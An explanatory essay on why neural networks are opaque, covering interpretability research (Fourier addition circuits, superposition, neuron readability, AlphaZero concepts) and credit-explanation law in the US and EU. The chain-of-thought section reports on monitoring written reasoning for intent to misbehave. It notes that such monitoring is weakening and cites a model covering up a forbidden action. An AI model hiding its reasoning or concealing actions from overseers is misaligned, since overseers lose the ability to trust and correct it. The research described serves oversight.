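For 100, the turn is twelve full circles plus 140.2 degrees, with a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640. For 50, it is six full circles plus 70.1 degrees, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940. The formulas combine these into a cosine of −0.86 and a sine of −0.50, which correspond to 210.3 degrees.

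The network then compares this point with the position of every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

The result is 1 if the two points coincide and falls as they move apart. A turn of 37 units comes to four full circles and 210.3 degrees, so 37 scores 1. But one frequency isn't enough, because at frequency 14 the number 45 is only 3.2 degrees away from 37 and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the two are almost on opposite sides of the circle. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies. If each counted equally, the totals for three possible answers would be:

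| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made performance significantly worse. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. The account also fitted 433 of the 512 neurons neatly, as each of these mainly followed a single frequency.

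The researchers came to understand the network by recognizing the waves, while its parameters stayed the same, so the number of parameters can't have been the main obstacle. The explanation did get shorter, since the trigonometric description is far shorter than a list of 227,000 numbers, and a defender of the size explanation could count that as a reduction in size. But it got shorter only because somebody found the right concept, and only for people who know some trigonometry. The case is weaker evidence about Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is opaque, because a network with 227,000 parameters is small only by the standards of modern language models.

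The same description helped explain the training. The network learned from 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but failed on the others until, after about 10,000 rounds, it suddenly got them right too, a delayed jump researchers call *grokking*. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could track them from the beginning. The network had been building the trigonometric method gradually since about round 1,400, and the jump came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to argue that dissection can explain how networks learn as well as how they work.

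Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single mechanism can solve. Another network may also learn the same task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues called the method above the "clock" algorithm, found networks that used a different one, which they called "pizza", and showed that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. As with Burrell's digit recognizer, someone who understands one network may learn little from it about the next.

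### More features than neurons

Few networks are this orderly. One neuron in the image network Inception v1, for example, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For several years their leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

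Suppose a network has two neurons but needs three features, for cats, cars and trees. The outputs of the two neurons are a point on a flat chart, and the network can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's output by the matching coordinate, adds the two results, and sets any negative total to zero. A photograph of a cat produces the outputs (1, 0). The reading for "cat" is 1, and the readings for "car" and "tree" are both −0.5, which become zero, so two neurons are enough here to pick out one of three features.

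If the photograph shows a cat and a car, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature has a reading of 0.5, half its normal strength. If it shows all three, the outputs cancel to (0, 0) and the next layer detects nothing. So the arrangement works well only when the features rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since an output of −0.5 from the first neuron could mean either a car or a tree.

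Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that neurons were no easier to interpret in the larger of their nine vision models, although they should be if superposition is the main reason neurons are puzzling.

Researchers try to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of many directions, usually far more than there are neurons, with only a few of them active at a time. Its loss has two parts:

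loss = (error in reproducing the activity)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. In the example, a car produces the outputs (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that described them one neuron at a time would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. With a separate direction for cars, it would need a strength of only 1, so the penalty favors the car direction. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each direction and try to name it.

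In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of one of its chatbots, Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders reproduced at least 65 percent of the variation in that layer's activity, but a person would still have to find out what the millions of features do and how they combine. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of leading models' workings at under 0.01 percent, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. There is no agreed way to measure this, so the number is best taken as an expert's rough impression.

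Autoencoders can also find readable features even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so finding readable features doesn't by itself prove that the network learned them in training. An autoencoder is a post-hoc approximation, like the one-line explanation "refuse renters". The original network doesn't use the autoencoder, which can leave out something the network relies on.

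### Are single neurons readable after all?

In 2026, several groups of researchers argued that this extra step may often be unnecessary. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that a language model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition, went further and argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread it.

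Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, returned to Inception v1. According to *Media Monitor*, the neuron that responds to cats and cars was found to respond to a V shape they share. Cammarata also retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

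These comparisons are close to fair tests of the two explanations. The neurons became readable when the design changed but the size didn't, and they stayed readable when the size changed. Both results count against the number of parameters as the reason people couldn't read the parts. However, they depend on someone's judgment of what is "easily interpretable", and Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. In Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's larger experiment, newer designs scored lower with human participants than GoogLeNet (another name for Inception v1). The models in that experiment differed in many ways besides the improvements Cammarata made, so the results don't directly contradict the essay, but they show that newer networks aren't automatically easier to read.

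Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model can output positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

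Better tools and newer models may explain much of that rise, but the counting method matters too. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A reader could count this as one job with offshoots or as three jobs. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak responses to include, but thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the path from "iy" to "do it yourself" is unintuitive but not nonintuitive, because a person can make sense of it once someone has traced it.

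*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, adds the name "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Somebody who saw only the texts that activate this neuron could easily conclude that it mixes two unrelated topics. An automated description of when it activates didn't mention "John".

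In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, and the two percentages can't be compared, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both together. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So each neuron may be readable even when the fact is spread over many of them.

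Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' contributions with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It brings out the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Because it translates activity into words, its results are easy to understand, but it seems likely to do worst with concepts that have no word, which are the ones a test for mismatch most needs to find.

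Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons can be used to predict what the neurons do. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron when the comparison was random text. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

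This is better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description would fail the tests. But telling a neuron's typical text from random text is fairly easy, much like choosing between the most and least wheel-like pictures in ImageNet. The descriptions are most precise for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic. They argue that weak activations matter less, because switching off the weakest 92.2 percent in the parts of the model they tested raised its loss by only 2.9 percent.

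That figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their loss could rise by no more than the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. A person following one prediction neuron by neuron would have about twenty times as much to read in the largest model, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

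The evidence from 2026 suggests that most neurons in the models studied respond to things people can describe, which makes mismatch a smaller problem than researchers had thought. Size is still a problem, because someone has to combine just as many neurons to explain an output. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in the same *Media Monitor* summary, calls Cammarata's post little more than a hunch and says that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch seems too harsh after the two November studies, but his point about the underlying problems is fair if the problem is to understand a whole model.

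A readable label can also be incomplete in a way that none of these tests was designed to catch. In an image network, a neuron labeled "cat" might respond partly to non-robust features, even if the photographs that activate it most all show cats.

A few labeled neurons can help a company find a dangerous behavior long before anyone can explain the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that seemed to represent harmful content and used them as detectors. These detectors generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to investigate models that had supposedly "unlearned" hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing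 it.

### Chess concepts that people didn't have

People already had concepts for the trigonometry in the addition network, which was centuries old, and for the V shape at the front of a car. If a network has learned something for which nobody has a concept, there may be no label for it. Chess is a good place to look for such cases, because machines play it better than people do and experts have a large vocabulary for describing positions.

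AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and its training did not reward playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could nevertheless predict many human chess concepts accurately from its internal activity. So a network can learn human concepts without human examples, presumably because those concepts help to win games.

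The overlap is only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. People also recognized metamers from the late layers of image networks less well, so in both cases the mismatch grows in later layers. The chess network's deeper layers might still contain the same human concepts in a form that is harder to detect, as the rotated network does with size and furriness, so low accuracy doesn't prove that they use concepts people lack.

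*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero. The researchers searched its internal activity for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from weaker alternatives, and treated each direction as a possible concept. To count as new, a concept had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games. To check that a concept could be taught, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the full version's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.

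They then taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters in three stages. The players first solved positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

This experiment was small, and no comparison group practiced for the same time without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the task. But it is the most direct evidence that a person can close part of the gap by learning, without anyone shrinking the program or translating its concepts into existing chess terms.

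The grandmasters, though, learned from examples rather than a definition, so a player who picks the right move more often may have acquired AlphaZero's concept without being able to state it. That is enough to win a game, but a loan officer who learned to predict a network's decisions in the same way would also need to be able to explain them, because a refused applicant needs a reason she can examine and dispute.

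Chess also has advantages that most fields lack. Grandmasters have spent their lives studying the game, and anyone who doubts a move can play on and see what happens. In medicine, it might take years to find out whether an unfamiliar concept learned by a machine predicts disease or only reflects the way one hospital keeps its records. Buckner's distinction between real patterns and artifacts matters because teaching doctors an artifact would make them worse at their jobs.

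### New words for machine concepts

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who write about the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, call these *alien concepts*, meaning roughly concepts that a model uses and people don't have. People may not have learned such a concept yet, as with the grandmasters, or they may be unable to learn it. Experiments on a few concepts can't rule out that some are unlearnable. An unlearnable concept would also be hard to recognize, since people might fail to learn a concept only because it was taught badly.

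*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, proposes a way of dealing with the first situation. It argues that people and models divide up the world differently and should therefore coin new words for what they need to communicate to each other. Each word should be general enough to reuse in other contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. Geirhos also led the experiments on texture and shape, and Kim worked on the AlphaZero study.

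Hewitt and colleagues developed a method that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model stores every word as a list of numbers, and training on examples of a concept adjusts only the new word's list, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For instance, a developer could train a new word on answers of a certain length, and a user who put that word in a request would get an answer of about that length. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the method with one word for the length of answers and another for their variety.

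In a follow-up later that year, Hewitt and other colleagues taught models new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the models to explain in ordinary language what the words meant. To check an explanation, they put it into a request in place of the new word and measured whether it changed the model's answers in the same way. Some explanations did, even though their wording seemed unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms".

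The check is good because it doesn't depend on whether the explanation sounds convincing. But people already understand length, variety and flattery, so these tests mostly show that a model can learn a new word for a human concept. Teaching people a word for a machine's concept is harder because, as the machine-only synonyms show, a word can work reliably on the model while meaning something quite different to the person who uses it.

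Naming a feature can help people understand what a rule says, but it doesn't make a nonintuitive rule intuitive. If lenders called applicants whose street numbers end in 7 "septals", everyone would understand the rule "subtract 15 points from septals", but they still wouldn't know why septals are more likely to default.

New terms also make a rule slower to follow. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, new concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines did. This is manageable for a specialist who uses the terms every day, as chess players do with their jargon, but probably not for someone who meets twenty new ones in a single refusal letter.

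### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. If a model used this text to reach its answer, reading it would get around both causes of opacity. The text is in ordinary words, so nobody has to work out what a neuron represents, and it is only a few pages long, while the underlying calculation involves billions of numbers.

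Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They call the method promising but imperfect, since some misbehavior will go unnoticed, and warn that it may be fragile because developers could weaken it by the way they build later models. For example, rewarding a model for harmless-looking reasoning might change what it writes without changing what it does.

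Gurnee and colleagues found that language models have a relatively small set of representations available for report and flexible reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Even a model whose written reasoning was completely accurate might therefore leave out most of its processing. People can't fully report their own processing either, as Burrell noticed about recognizing a 7. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's debt is too high. Even if the debt is too high and that is a good reason to refuse, the text alone can't show whether the model would have approved the same application from a different address. To find out, the lender would have to change the address and run the model again.

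In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, including by reading their written reasoning, are weakening.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into monitoring a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey also writes that the team has shifted from its long-term aim of breaking networks down completely into understandable parts to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Much of that research starts with a specific question, such as what led a model to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do. Investigators can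 sometimes answer such a question by examining a small part of the network, whereas a complete account might be too long for anyone to use.

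## Disclosure, reasons and documentation: the record in law and practice

An applicant who is refused credit can't dissect the lender's network because she has no access to it. She has the lender's letter and whatever else the law entitles her to request. Legislators and courts have been extending those rights since the 1970s, but most of the measures address one source of opacity and do little about the others.

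### Trade secrets

Companies can claim trade-secret protection only for methods they deliberately keep secret, and Selbst and Barocas point out that this gives them a reason to restrict access. Companies also often keep models secret because they fear people will game them, but this reason is weaker for a lender than for a spam filter. If an applicant learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time, her score rises because she has become a better risk. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this counts as gaming.

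A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her credit standing insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. The agency had already sent her a score that showed very good credit and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

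A federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019 and the ruling became final, but the agency told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the ruling CK was trying to enforce.

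The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with EU law. The procedure resembles Pasquale's trusted auditor, in that an official learns how the model works and decides how much of it to disclose to CK.

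Anthropic and OpenAI gave independent evaluators access in late 2026. The public depends on those evaluators much as CK depends on the official, but with less protection, because an evaluator, unlike a court, usually can't compel a company to cooperate. Access also solves only the problem of secrecy. An evaluator who could see every weight in a language model would still have to work out what the weights do, which the company's own researchers are still trying to do.

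### Who can use what a company discloses

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what CK should receive. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor (such as CK's date of birth, address and sex), the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account.

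Most people without training in statistics couldn't do much with that list. The CJEU ruled that a company can't meet its duty to explain by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also ruled that complexity doesn't release a company from that duty.

This makes the explanation easier to read but harder to check. CK's score contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract, and somebody with the formula and her values could have found out why. A plain-language explanation could be just as wrong as the score without anyone noticing. The CJEU dealt with part of this problem by saying the agency must explain any difference between the actual result and the one it sent her. It would be better still if applicants got the short explanation and somebody with the right training routinely checked it against the model.

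Disclosing source code has a similar weakness. Selbst and Barocas mention draft legislation in New York City that focused on it, though the final bill only set up a task force to consider different approaches. They warn that even people with some programming training may not understand the code. The training code for a learned model also reveals less about its decisions than the weights do.

Burrell proposed education as the remedy for lack of expertise, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, includes a modest version. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now only have to take measures to support it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that companies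 don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The duty covers staff and others who operate the systems on a company's behalf, so a loan officer may learn when to question a score, but the duty doesn't extend to training the applicant.

### How US lenders choose their reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals for about half a century. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974, prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles a refused applicant to "specific reasons". According to a 1976 Senate report, these explanations would teach people how to improve their credit and discourage lenders from discriminating. Under Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

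The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of the application being complete. If the lender used a scoring system, it must give the principal reasons for the decision, and these must be factors that the system actually scored. The commentary doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

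To find the principal reasons, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The commentary accepts either the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender's scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 90. An applicant scores 60, and the lender wants to give her two reasons for the denial. The largest shortfalls under each method are in bold.

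| Factor | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 | 29 | 4 | 40 | **15** |
| Income | 18 | 22 | 4 | 27 | **9** |
| Length of employment | 8 | 20 | **12** | 15 | 7 |
| Length of residence | 9 | 20 | **11** | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 91 | 31 | 94 | 34 |

People who barely pass this scorecard tend to have poor payment records and make up for them with many years in the same job and home. The applicant falls short of this group on length of employment and residence, but falls short of applicants as a whole on payment history and income. The lender can accurately cite either pair of reasons in its letter, although the pairs don't overlap. From the first, she might conclude that she should stay in her current job and home, and from the second, that she should pay her bills on time and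 find a better-paid job.

Neither letter gives her enough information to get the loan. If she raised both factors in the first letter to the average the lender used, she would have 83 points. Doing the same after the second letter would give her 84, and the lender would refuse her again at either score.

Two reasons can't convey what four numbers and a pass mark do, even though this scorecard is short and every factor in it makes sense. Selbst and Barocas make a similar point with an example from Winnie Taylor. An applicant misses the pass mark by one point on a scorecard with eight factors. One more point on any factor would have been enough, so all eight are principal reasons. Telling her how the scorecard works and that she missed by one point would help her more than listing all eight.

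Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Under the commentary, a notice may read "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". An applicant who has lived at the same address for two years would get 27 points for residence from the lender with the odd residence rule that Taylor described. If the notice gives "length of residence" as a reason, she will probably assume that she should stay longer, but she would get 39 points as soon as she moved.

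### Reasons from a complex model

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on debt, so income may have no separate points to compare with an average. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, but similarity is hard to judge when the original calculation isn't possible. A lender could use a post-hoc explanation, but one like "refuse renters", which cites a fact that isn't among the network's inputs, would break the rule that reasons must be factors the system actually scored.

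Many lenders avoid the problem by keeping their models simple. Selbst and Barocas report that credit models commonly include a constraint that makes the score move in only one direction as each input rises, partly so that software can generate the reasons. The duty to give reasons may therefore have improved transparency more by influencing which models lenders build than through the letters that state those reasons.

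Regulators have also addressed complex models directly. Regulation B comes with a sample form listing 24 reasons, including "other", and most lenders choose from this list because using the form properly protects them legally. In a circular, the CFPB (2023) addressed whether lenders that use AI may rely on the list even when it doesn't accurately describe their reasons. In the accompanying announcement, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons however complex the algorithm is. For instance, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of how she spends money, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would need to give more detail about the spending that led to the cut.

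An agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, and the CFPB rescinded or withdrew a number of rules and guidance documents in 2025, according to its *Rules & policy* page. But the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circular, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The bureau amended that regulation, effective July 21, 2026, but the summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) doesn't list the notices among the affected provisions.

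According to the commentary on the rules, a lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. This reduces secrecy, because the applicant learns that the lender used the factor. But the lender does not have to explain why older cars should predict default, so the notice does not address nonintuitiveness.

### The European right to an explanation

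US notices list the facts that counted in the decision about an applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also requires a description of how the system uses them. When a computer makes a decision without human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the main cases where the GDPR permits these decisions, she can also give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

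Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The CJEU settled the question in CK's case, finding "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Without knowing why she was refused, she can't effectively contest the refusal.

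The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the introduction's loan example, the applicant has an income of $60,000 and a debt of $25,000. The lender could tell her that it would have approved her with a debt below $20,000. She could understand that without seeing the formula, and she would know what to aim for, as long as paying down the debt didn't change anything else the lender scores.

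Such answers can reveal more about a simple model than about a complex one. Suppose another applicant, with an income of 40, learns that his debt limit is 10. If the two applicants compare letters and know that the rule is linear, they can draw a line through the two points and predict the lender's decision for everyone. For a network with a hundred interacting inputs, the same two answers would reveal almost nothing about other applicants. A company with a simple model therefore has more reason to claim trade secrecy, even though its model is easier to explain.

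An explanation of this type can be useful even if nobody understands the whole model, so it avoids the problem of size for that one decision. But it doesn't help when the rule makes no sense, since a lender could truthfully tell applicants that they would have been approved if their street number had ended in 8.

*Article 86* of the AI Act also lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the uses that an annex to the act lists as high-risk. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists evaluating people's creditworthiness among the high-risk uses.

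*Article 113*, as amended, applies the act in general from August 2, 2026, but delays the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation appears to be in force already, because the European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in a different chapter, which is not on the list of delays. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also delayed the rules that define those systems, so people will probably get little use out of it before December 2027.

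An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the right may have limited practical effect even then, because it covers only high-risk systems and a similar right already exists under the GDPR. The right could still help in the common situation where a loan officer reads the score and makes the final decision. The lender may argue that the GDPR right doesn't apply because the decision wasn't fully automated, but Article 86 covers decisions that someone takes "on the basis of the output" of a system, which is broad enough to include the loan officer's.

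### What one person's explanation can't show

Suppose a lender refuses 60 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 white applicants with similar incomes. Each of the 90 refusal letters accurately gives length of employment as the reason. An applicant with one letter cannot see the difference in refusal rates between the groups, but an auditor with all 200 decisions would.

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity, partly because such a right misses effects on whole groups. That is a good reason to add audits, but not to give up individual explanations, because an audit would not tell a refused applicant whether the lender had confused her with somebody else or recorded her income incorrectly.

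An audit of outcomes can find harm, but it does not explain the model. The auditor only needs to compare decisions, so the audit works on a model of any size, whether or not its features have names. ProPublica, for example, studied COMPAS scores without having the formula.

The auditor does need to know who belongs to which group. Regulation B sometimes restricts collecting this information, and the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as race. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act is meant to make testing easier by letting companies use such data to detect and correct bias if other data isn't enough. Companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends.

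The legal effect of an audit depends on which law applies. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended it, unless there is a legitimate business reason and no equally effective alternative that does less harm. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas thought it very likely that applicants could use this doctrine under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The 2026 change to Regulation B expressly eliminates the doctrine under that Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact have not changed. An audit that finds the same gap at a mortgage lender and a credit card company could therefore have more legal force against the mortgage lender.

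### Recording how a model was built

Selbst and Barocas propose that developers document their goals, the limits they worked under, the choices they made as a result, and how people use the model's output. These records are meant to help people judge rules that are readable but strange.

Some of this information isn't in the model, because lenders can use identical weights in different ways. One lender may refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 percent. A credit union with the same model may have a loan officer review anyone between 40 and 60 percent. A predatory lender could use it to find people in poor neighborhoods who will accept unnecessarily high interest rates.

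Selbst and Barocas describe a model that Chicago police used to predict which 400 people were most likely to be involved in violent crime over the next year. The city sought money for the project by saying it would offer those people more social services, but in the end it only put them under surveillance. Even a perfect explanation of the predictions would not have revealed this, but a record of the intended use might have, because somebody could have compared it with what the police did.

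Selbst and Barocas consider two ways to give people access to such records. Companies could publish an impact statement, modeled on the ones that US environmental law has required since 1970, that describes the options they rejected as well as the one they chose. Or the records could stay private until an outsider gains the right to see them, for example through a lawsuit. The GDPR already requires a private assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. If the assessment shows a high risk to people's rights, the company has to consult the data protection authority.

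They illustrate the benefit with an invented lender that uses data from social media. The data predict default reliably, though nobody can explain why. Journalists discover that the model disadvantages Black applicants, some of whom sue. When their lawyer asks the lead engineer why social media should have anything to do with credit, she can only answer that the data predict default. If the court required an intuitive link, the lender would lose at that point.

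With records, she might show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it had made the racial gap *smaller*. Banning the strange feature would then have hurt the people the law was meant to protect. Or the records might show that more intuitive features worked as well but cost too much to collect, which is a weaker excuse. The court would still have to decide whether either reason was good enough, but it would have better evidence than whether the feature sounds sensible.

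This is the only measure in the legal record aimed directly at nonintuitiveness, but its weakness is access to the records. In the example, a disparate impact claim lets the applicants' lawyer question the engineer. Regulation B no longer supports that claim, so unless a court reads the act differently or another law applies, applicants might never see the lender's records, however good they are.

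Companies also may not keep good records without pressure. Kroll describes poorly documented development as "remarkably common", even for systems that significantly affect people. The Austrian credit agency gave CK no further information even after losing in court. The AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems, but mainly for the use of regulators and the bodies that certify the systems. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

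### Is inscrutability an excuse?

Kroll argues that companies should never be able to defend a system by saying that nobody can understand it. Somebody decided the system was fit for its purpose and must have had reasons, which others can examine. Advertising companies may be unable to say why someone saw a particular ad, but they keep paying for their systems because they have measured the results and like them. If a company has no such reasons, Kroll would call the decision to use the system malpractice.

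Kroll uses safety engineering as an example to follow. Engineers start with properties that must always hold, such as a plane responding whenever the pilot moves a control. They work out what this requires, which might include several motors on each moving surface in case one fails, and then test whether the finished plane meets the requirement. Aviation systems are extremely complex, but their makers can give strong guarantees about how the systems behave.

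A lender could adopt the same approach. It might require that an applicant's street number never affect the decision, then run 10,000 old applications through the model twice, changing only the street number the second time. If any decision changed, the model would fail. The test wouldn't require reading the model's weights, so it would work equally well for a scorecard and for a network with billions of parameters. An outside auditor could repeat it if the lender provided a way to run the model.

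This is a strong answer to the excuse that a model is too large, but a less complete answer to the mismatch between human and machine perception, because people can test only for properties they have thought of and know how to change. A street number is easy to alter, but if the network relied on a faint, unnamed pattern in the applicant's bank statements, nobody would know to test for it. Testing many statements might show that the model was accurate, but not whether the pattern was a sound reason to refuse someone.

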